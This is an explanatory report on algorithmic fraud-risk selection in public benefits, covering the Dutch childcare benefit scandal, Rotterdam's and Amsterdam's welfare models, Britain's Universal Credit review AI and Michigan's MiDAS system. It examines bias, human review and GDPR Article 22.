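The Dutch tax authority assessed the risks of its fraud model only after it had stopped using the model. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model chose which claims for childcare and housing benefit staff would check by hand. Managers shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and approved its data protection impact assessment in March 2021, according to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), the finance ministry. By then, the treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefit had brought down the government. Tens of thousands of them had faced false accusations of fraud, although officials reviewed every file that the model selected.

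Childcare benefit refunds part of the cost of registered childcare to parents who work or study. The poorest families get up to 96% of the cost and the richest about a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to repay money they have already spent on childcare. Poor parents face the largest repayment demands because they receive the largest benefits.

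### How the model chose files

Before each monthly payment, the model compared new and changed claims with past claims that staff had found correct or incorrect. It used a few dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare, to give each claim a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to review. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number at 100 a month.

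The score was used for risk selection, meaning it could start a check but not decide a claim. A high score meant that a claim resembled others that had turned out to be incorrect, whether through fraud or an honest mistake.

Staff also fed reviewed claims back into the model as new examples, so a reviewer's error could affect later scores. If the office lost a parent's documents and cut her benefit, her claim might count as incorrect and raise the scores of parents like her. The ministry does not report that this happened. Staff added randomly chosen claims as well, which would have weakened the effect.

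One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says the indicator was included because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes, and because the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had collected benefits using false addresses, was widely reported in 2013. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document its use only from March 2016 to October 2018, and found that use unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign applicants must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence.

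Staff dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. Outside scrutiny had achieved little by then. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and it did not correct that statement until April 2019.

### What happened to a parent with a high score

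1. The tax authority held back money. Amnesty describes this as an immediate suspension of payments, but the ministry's account is more specific. A parent with a new claim got nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took several months. A parent who already received the benefit and had asked for more continued to get the old amount, without the increase.

2. An official checked the claim against the legal requirements and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents.

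3. The parent tried to find out what was wrong. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which information was incorrect or which evidence was missing often got no answer.

4. The official decided. If the parent did not send the documents, or the office failed to record them properly, the official reduced or stopped the benefit. The ministry admits that parents wrongly lost money in this way.

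5. The tax authority demanded money back. A missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the childcare costs could be enough for it to reclaim the benefit for a whole year.

A parent could object, but the tax authority handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the official who had made the decision, according to the Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). If she went to court, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, often ruled against her.

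### What the reviewer knew

Amnesty International states that the officials who manually reviewed claims received no information about why a claim had a high score. The data protection authority's report also found that officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, and it quotes a written statement by the tax authority that officials did not know why the system had selected a case. The Ministry of Finance added in 2021 that officials did not know the score either. The parliamentary inquiry does not settle what reviewers knew, because its remit covered ministers and senior officials and excluded lower-ranking staff. The other accounts agree, but they all rely on what the tax authority disclosed about its own procedure.

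A reviewer who does not know the risk score may judge the file more fairly, given Green's evidence that such scores skew people's judgement. But these reviewers worked in a supervision team that received claims for extra checks, so they had reason to be suspicious of a file without knowing why. They could not test the suspicion, or drop it once the parent had explained. If a long journey to the childcare centre had raised the score, for example, a parent could have explained that her mother lived near the centre and collected the child.

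The reviewers' ignorance explains only part of the officials' silence toward parents. An official who found an unsigned contract knew that the signature was missing, regardless of what the model did, and could have told the parent.

### All or nothing

The recoveries were severe because of what the Dutch call the "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a parent who had not paid her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. For example, a hypothetical parent whose childcare costs 12,000 euros a year receives 96% of that, or 11,520 euros, and should pay the remaining 480 euros herself. If she pays only 300, she has to repay the full 11,520 euros, 64 times the 180 euros she failed to pay. Spread over 24 months, the repayment is 480 euros a month, as much as her own share for a whole year.

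Under a proportional rule, she would keep 96% of the 11,820 euros that the childcare provider received, or 11,347.20 euros, so she would owe 172.80 euros.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the law did not explicitly require the harsher result. In 2009 the tax authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit if a parent had not paid her share. The lawyer thought the strict reading was arguable, but saw room for a proportional approach and advised officials to judge each case individually. The tax authority chose the strict reading, and the Council of State accepted it until October 2019. The tax authority then used the court's rulings to justify continuing. In December 2012 officials told the responsible minister that the law left no alternative to full recovery.

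Parliament had also passed the 2005 benefits law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The Council of State, which also advises on legislation, had recommended one. The government essentially argued that the benefits department had to operate mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt its work.

### A target for savings

In 2013 the finance ministry gave the benefits department 25 million euros for extra checks. The department had to earn this money back every year by reducing undue payments, and its directors managed the department with that figure in mind until 2019. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

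The all-or-nothing approach made such a target much easier to reach. If every case resembled the hypothetical parent's and the whole demand counted as a saving, about 2,170 cases a year would have brought in 25 million euros. Under the proportional rule, the department would have needed about 145,000 such cases.

The Dutch department had a financial reason to neglect the parents it wrongly accused, because a parent whom a reviewer cleared contributed nothing to its fraud savings target. This is a stronger reason than that of an agency that skips careful checks because they cost more than they save, which is only indifferent to the people it wrongly accuses. The target applied to the department and may not have been passed on to individual reviewers as a quota. One lesson witnesses drew at the inquiry was that an organisation should not have to cover a shortfall in fraud savings from its own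 budget, because this gives it an institutional interest in finding fraud.

### Intent, gross negligence and the 3,000-euro rule

Parents who owed money could ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments they could afford. After two years, the tax authority stopped actively collecting whatever remained. The authority refused this plan to parents if it thought their debt was due to intent or gross negligence. *Richtlijnen verwijtbaarheid kinderopvangtoeslag* (2015), its guidelines on blame, counted gross carelessness as gross negligence. Parents with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and those who fell behind could lose their car or home. Other agencies could also refuse to help them with their debts.

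By early 2016, about 7,000 requests for payment plans were waiting. According to *Versnellingsmaatregelen TG-304* (2016), an internal memo on speeding up the work, staff at the time checked for intent or gross negligence in every request that included more than 1,500 euros of childcare benefit debt. In the memo, officials proposed skipping this check and automatically applying the label "intent or gross negligence" to anyone who owed more than 3,000 euros. The hypothetical parent who underpaid by 180 euros would have owed well over that amount.

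Amnesty presents the 3,000-euro rule as established practice, along with a similar threshold for parents who received more than 10,000 euros a year. But its source for the 3,000-euro rule, the parliamentary inquiry, describes it only as a proposal. The inquiry committee received the memo the day after its last public hearing, and still did not know what had happened with the memo when it finished its report.

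There is better evidence that staff applied the label carelessly. Between 2012 and 2019, the tax authority gave it to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. In a sample that the government examined in 2020, the label was unjustified by that year's standards in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases where officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so it does not mean that 94% were proven innocent. Internal notes from 2019 show that staff had rejected about two thirds of requests for payment plans because of supposed intent or gross negligence, often without a second person checking. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare too late.

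### What the model did and what people did

| Harm | Who or what caused it | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check and delayed payment | The model, within limits set by staff capacity | It selected the claim |
| Wrongful correction | Reviewing officials and poor record-keeping | It selected the claim, but did not judge it |
| Recovery of a whole year's benefit | The tax authority's reading of the law, upheld by the Council of State | None |
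| Refusal of a payment plan | Officials who assumed intent or gross negligence | None |
| Sudden loss of benefits for whole groups | Officials acting on suspicions about childcare providers | None |

The harm to whole groups began with the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team the tax authority set up in 2013 to pursue organisers of fraud. When CAF suspected a childcare provider, the benefits department could stop payments to all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were honest. In the CAF 11 case, investigators concluded that the provider had not committed fraud, but the department still treated the parents as suspects.

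Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found discrimination outside the model. In some fraud investigations, staff looked up the nationality of groups of applicants.

The tax authority used the model only for provisional payments, not for the checks after the end of the year, so a parent could face full recovery without having had a high score. The all-or-nothing approach was also older than the model. The ministry says the model was meant to prevent large recoveries by catching mistakes before they built up for months. That would have helped parents if a small mistake had led to a small correction.

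The model still influenced who suffered. Among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, the ministry found a disproportionate number of people who were single, lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality or had a family income below 20,000 euros. It attributes part of this to the higher benefits that poor families receive, but does not rule out bias. Being checked is dangerous when any small mistake can cost a parent a year's benefit. If two groups make such mistakes equally often and officials check one group ten times as often, that group will receive ten times as many ruinous repayment demands, even if every reviewer applies the rules identically.

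In its letter, the ministry wrote that people with these characteristics are clearly visible among the wronged parents, but it did not report how many of those parents the model had selected.

### Resignation and compensation

Journalists and members of parliament did more to expose the scandal than any reviewer. Questions from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL led the tax authority to re-examine CAF 11 in 2019, and it found that the grounds for suspicion had been weak. The government replaced the all-or-nothing approach with proportional recovery in December 2019 and resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, later examined why the scandal had been possible.

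By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received at least 30,000 euros, according to Amnesty International. Officials have since finished nearly all the individual assessments, as the government reported in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as damage to their health. Four in five applicants choose a foundation that listens to their story and then estimates the damage, although the government's online route is faster. The foundation settles about 300 claims a month but would need to settle 675 for all eligible people to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In October the government expected to miss that deadline and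 put the cost of a year's delay at about 200 million euros, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The scandal also harmed the children of affected parents. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), an official report on affected families whose children the authorities took into care, describes lasting damage to the relationship between parents and children. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

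### Would better-informed reviewers have helped?

An obvious remedy is to tell officials why they are checking a file, which they did not know here. The tax authority planned to do this in the model's successor, which it tested on 500 housing benefit claims in 2021. The new model used simple indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The reviewer would know which indicator had flagged the claim and would tell the applicant, who could then explain or correct the figure. If reviewers had known why the old model selected files, they might also have noticed that nationality was a factor and objected.

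This would have helped parents whose claims were correct, because with a specific question to answer, they would have been less likely to lose their benefit over an unnecessary document. It would have done much less for parents who had made a small mistake. Suppose 100 parents have high scores, 30 with nothing wrong in their files and 70 with a minor error. A perfectly informed reviewer clears the 30 and finds all 70 errors, and under the all-or-nothing approach, those 70 parents each lose a year's benefit. A careless reviewer who misses some of the errors spares the parents who made them.

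On paper, these parents already had the human reviewer that Article 22 of the GDPR is meant to secure, but that reviewer had no power to ask them for 172.80 euros instead of 11,520. The tax authority could have given its staff that power in 2009, when its lawyer thought the law allowed it. After the Council of State approved the strict reading of the law, an individual official had almost no room to depart from it, however much she knew about the parent.

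Even a well-informed senior official could not change the outcome. In March 2017 the benefits department's legal coordinator wrote in a memo to its management team that the department had made mistakes in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told the responsible minister about the memo.

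## Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain: choosing whom to investigate

An investigation can damage an innocent person's finances and health before anyone reaches a decision. Agencies that use software for risk selection commonly leave out this harm when they say that the algorithm only suggests whom to check and a person decides. Their description is often accurate. The Dutch tax authority, for example, could truthfully say that its childcare model never ruled a claim incorrect, because an official always did that. The description also helps agencies legally, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made solely by machine, and it reassures the public that nobody loses a benefit because of a score.

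### What Rotterdam's model scored

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture developed the first version, and the city took over in 2018. The developers trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, so that it gave high scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, to people who resembled those with incorrect benefits. Each year officials ranked all recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). These cases made up at most a third of the city's investigations. Staff chose the rest in other ways, for example by picking single men in a certain neighbourhood.

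The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Some were facts, such as gender or how often the person had emailed the city. Others were caseworkers' opinions, such as how well the person could convince others. If a caseworker noted that someone showed signs of low self-esteem, perhaps to get her help, the note could count against her.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested such material in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, and the city added the model itself when it faced possible court action. With the magazine *WIRED*, the reporters rebuilt the scoring system so that they could change one detail about a person and see how the score moved. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the model had picked for investigation in 2021, entered her own details. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm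 Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) gives the results:

| Detail entered | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (an imaginary average recipient) | 0.348 |
| No plan for finding work | 0.417 |
| 20 years in the same home | 0.389 |
| Home outside central Rotterdam | above 0.4 |
| Female instead of male | 0.512 |
| Remaining details, including a son and a divorce | 0.643 |

How much each detail changes a person's score may depend on the details entered before it, so being a woman would not add the same amount to everyone's score. Overall, the reporters found that women, parents, young people and people who were not fluent in Dutch got higher scores. Experts told them the model performed little better than random selection.

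Rotterdam states in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, a public entry about the model in the Algorithm Register, that the model did not process age. However, the reporters found age on the list of inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

### What an investigation costs an innocent person

Investigators found no wrongdoing by Ceelie in 2021 or in an earlier investigation in 2015. She says that she had to explain why her brother had sent her 150 euros for her sixtieth birthday, and that the city took more than five months to close the case.

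Imane, a mother of three whom the model ranked as high risk, had to attend an interview a few weeks after abdominal surgery. She brought her rental contract, passports and months of bank statements. The investigators said the statements were the wrong ones and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. An investigation in 2019 had already cost her a month's benefits. Other recipients describe searches of their homes. Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, *The Digital Welfare State*, quotes a woman who told a city committee that officials arrived in threes and went through everything, including the laundry basket.

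People can suffer in the same way when staff choose whom to investigate without an algorithm. Staff chose to investigate a group of single men, including one whom the reporters call Oran. The city accused him of fraud over a loan from a relative and withheld 6,000 euros, which it refunded in 2021 after two court appeals.

### What Rotterdam's consultants could not see

Annemarie de Rotte, the director of Rotterdam's income department, told the reporters that human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. In its register entry, the city argues that the chance of bias was limited because the model determined only who was invited to an interview. Consultants investigated everyone in the same way, regardless of how the city had selected them.

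A consultant can correct a false suspicion about the person she is investigating, but she cannot correct a skewed selection and may not notice it. Suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 single mothers and 20,000 other people, and 10% of each group are overpaid. The model selects 700 mothers and 300 others for investigation, and the consultants make no mistakes.

| | Single mothers | Other recipients |
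|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Investigated | 700 | 300 |
| Overpaid | 70 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Cleared | 630 | 270 |
| Share of all correctly paid people who face an investigation | 7% | 1.5% |

A correctly paid mother is more than four times as likely to be investigated as anyone else who is correctly paid. The selection still looks fair to the consultants, because one in ten of the people investigated turns out to be overpaid, both among mothers and among everyone else. The consultants might notice that they see a lot of mothers, but that could be because mothers are overpaid more often. To find out, the city would have to investigate some people the model had not picked, ideally a random sample.

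In 2021, Rotterdam's public auditor, the Court of Audit, warned that some of the data could lead to biased results, and criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human methods they replaced. The city stopped using the model and tried to develop a better one, but gave up because it could not rule out that information such as language skills would reveal a person's origin. By 2023 it was selecting people at random.

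Random selection spreads the burden of investigation evenly, but it can burden more people. In the hypothetical city, 1,000 random investigations would find about 100 overpaid people and trouble 900 who were not overpaid. A model that was right one time in five would find 100 overpaid people in 500 investigations and trouble only 400 others. Rotterdam lost little by dropping a model that was barely better than chance, but a city with an accurate model would have reason to keep it, partly for the recipients' sake.

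### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or, in some cases, visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to pass on. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection, so the project was meant to serve both the city and applicants.

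The developers used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid information that could reveal these indirectly, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each characteristic contributes to a score. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

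Amsterdam defined fairness to mean that people with nothing wrong in their applications should run the same risk of being flagged for investigation, whatever group they belong to. In the hypothetical city above, a tester would compare the 7% with the 1.5%. Amsterdam's team ran this test on the model and, unusually, on the caseworkers too.

| Who or what selected applicants | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
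|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| Smart Check, first test (May 2022) | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Smart Check after correction | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally likely |
| Smart Check in the live pilot (2023) | Dutch nationals and women |

In the first test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It had learned from 3,400 past investigations, which may have reflected investigators' prejudices. The developers corrected this by giving less weight in training to non-Western applicants with significant errors in their applications and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers at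 finding applications that deserved a closer look.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was not reassured. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants as a whole fairly and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. He also objected in principle to judging people by data about others' past behaviour.

In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed, so that evaluators could compare the results. Smart Check was meant to reduce the number of people flagged for investigation but increased it, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. The reporters' analysis found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not tested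 for. With so few applications, part of the reversal may have been chance, but the city could no longer show that the model was fair.

### The council that wanted Smart Check stopped

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. City employees first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalled one member, Anke van der Vliet. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

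The 3% figure is a weaker argument than it may seem, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes and caseworkers already screened every application. If the model had worked, fewer innocent people would have faced an investigation. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have supported it, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But the members had good reason to doubt the model would work as planned, and in the pilot it did not.

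The project team wanted to test for about another year. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. After the childcare scandal, a politician who ignored such a result would have taken a serious risk, so Groot Wassink's interests coincided with the applicants'.

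| | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | The applications they reviewed, one at a time | Flag an application or let it through |
| Pilot evaluators | Wrongful flags by group, for the groups they tested | Correct the model and report the results |
| Participation Council | The city's plans, and what an investigation is like for recipients | Advise the city |

The caseworkers could not discover their own bias from individual files. The evaluators discovered it because they had data on many decisions, but they were testing whether the city selected people fairly, while the council mainly objected to the city scoring people at all. The council was the most clearly on the recipients' side and had the least power. City officials took its advice on how to improve the model but ignored its advice to stop. They stopped 20 months later, when the evaluators' results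 gave them their own reason to.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose selections its own test had found biased. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

### Selection as a decision in its own right

In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that an automated system makes a decision even when it only selects people for a check. The tax ministry had asked whether it needed new legislation for the software that picks tax returns for manual review. The authority's reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), set out rules for risk selection by public bodies in general. It treats any system's choice that has consequences for an individual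 as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it requires a human to intervene between the selection and its consequences.

Agencies may still use risk selection, because the effects of an ordinary check are usually too minor for the ban in Article 22 to apply. In the authority's view, an agency needs no special law if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
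2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. The selected person faces consequences only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection and the reason for it, at the latest when she receives the final decision.

The intervention is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. If in practice the computer alone determines who gets a home visit, and the official does not know exactly how the selection rule works, the authority regards the decision as fully automated and unlawful unless a specific law allows it. The officials who checked childcare claims without knowing why the model had picked those claims would not have met this standard. To meet it, Rotterdam's consultants would have had to understand a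 model with 315 inputs.

Even an official who understands the rule cannot tell from a single file whether the selection is skewed. The first two conditions address this. The authority notes that criteria can look harmless and still select too many people from one group, so the agency must examine the results as well as the criteria. If nobody can properly examine the criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, the agency may not use the rule, because the people selected could not challenge the rule effectively in court.

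The authority also distinguishes ordinary inconvenience from effects of selection that are serious in themselves:

| Normally not significant | Significant, or likely to be |
|---|---|
| Having to supply more information | Repeated intrusive investigations because of one past automated selection |
| Getting a tax assessment later | Automatic sharing of a risk label with other agencies |
| A higher chance that a real mistake comes to light | A persistently and substantially higher chance of checks and corrections for certain groups |

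The line suits taxpayers better than people on welfare, because a taxpayer can usually wait for an assessment, but Imane could not wait long for food money. The authority does say agencies must judge the effects case by case, and that particularly vulnerable groups may need additional safeguards, such as a chance to speak to an official before the decision.

It also calls for automation to work in the citizen's favour. The system should flag signs that someone has made a mistake to her own disadvantage too, so that she can correct it. De Zwart made a similar suggestion in Amsterdam, where he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

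The tax authority was far from meeting the conditions. In August 2025 the data protection authority set out its concerns in a letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), and asked for a plan by 1 December to test every selection tool. The tax authority had reported using more than 100. For over half, it had based the criteria on general experience or had not documented any basis. It did not seem to check regularly for discrimination. Some tools involved no human intervention, and for others the tax authority did not know whether a person was involved. The data protection authority acknowledged that human intervention is not always necessary, because some selections have no significant effects. But an agency cannot promise that a person always decides if it does not know whether a person is involved.

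### Britain's test on Universal Credit

The British government made that promise again in November 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review and says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes.

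The reviews are part of a programme called Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether claimants are getting the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a case identified as at risk may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 per review. According to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the programme has grown quickly since 2022 and will reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

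The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% that DWP had expected. So four out of five reviews checked people whose claims were correct, and a better selection method could spare many of them. DWP has used a similar argument for an older model that scores requests for advance payments. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, argues that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and create extra work for honest claimants.

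But that model also shows why accuracy is not enough. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the civil liberties group obtained internal documents showing consistent, statistically significant bias in the model's scores. The department already uses automation and data matching to find cases for the reviews, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*.

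The department now expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030; its first target was £2 billion by 2026–27. A reviewer who finds an underpayment helps the claimant but does not contribute to these savings. The reviews can also do harm whatever they find. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a disabled woman said the department had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. The new model may have had nothing to do with her reviews, and the Dutch advice does not apply in Britain. But she describes the kind of repetition that the Dutch authority considers serious in itself, and a staff member who conducts one review fairly cannot undo the earlier ones.

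A month before the test made the news, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics, such as race or disability. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and listed Targeted Case Reviews among its other measures against fraud and error. The reply is compatible with the test, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. The department gave no figures on who gets selected.

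## Michigan's unemployment fraud system with and without human review

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could accuse people of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money without anyone at the agency looking at the case. Staff took part in other cases during this period. The agency later re-examined both groups of cases, so we can compare how often the system was wrong with and without a human reviewer.

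The agency ordered the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) adds that the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, and that the agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency therefore started the project to stop its own losses.

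### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Five people the agency had accused later sued several officials and contractors, including FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that managed the project. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency supplied. A fully automated accusation went through five steps.

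1. MiDAS flagged a mismatch between a claimant's records and what her employer had reported. Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Averaging gives her $400 in every week, so she seems to have hidden nine weeks of wages.

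2. MiDAS sent her a questionnaire. If she had chosen electronic letters, it went to her online account and she had 10 days to answer. On paper she had 14. The email told her only to check her account, which she had little reason to do if she no longer received benefits. MiDAS judged claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. The form did not warn her that silence would count as fraud.

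3. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS found that she had intentionally committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The software had no way of determining intent.

4. The agency demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.

5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then had her tax refunds seized. If that was not enough, the agency garnished her wages, which means that it took part of them directly from her employer.

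Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had left voluntarily, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. Cahoo did not answer the questionnaire in her online account. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She later admitted under oath that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits.

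Appealing was slow even for people who knew about the accusation. The number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported. Carr writes that many of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt.

### How often the findings were wrong

Accounts of MiDAS often say that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving staff. The Associated Press (2017) reported both figures on 3 May 2017, when the agency was about halfway through reviewing the cases involving staff. The 93% came from an initial review in 2016, and Michigan Building Trades gives the count behind it. For the cases involving staff, the agency's 3 May announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), gives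 47.5%. The final count appeared in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). All the original findings date from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Count published | Who handled the cases | Cases re-examined | Findings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
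| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better comparison is therefore 85% against 44%, because both figures come from the finished review. They leave out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals.

A person whose fraud finding was overturned could still owe money. The agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had averaged the wages, and it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to supply them, so some reversals reflect missing evidence. The original findings were still errors, because the agency had punished people for fraud it could not prove.

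The difference between 85% and 44% may overstate or understate how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The computer could close a case as soon as the deadline for a reply passed, so investigators may have received more of the cases in which somebody had answered and there was evidence to weigh. Suppose that, whoever decides, 90% of findings are wrong when the claimant has not replied and 40% are wrong when she has. If 90% of the computer's cases and 8% of the investigators' cases are unanswered, the error rates are 85% and 44%, even though the investigators have not corrected anything. If investigators instead received the harder cases, the difference understates how much they helped.

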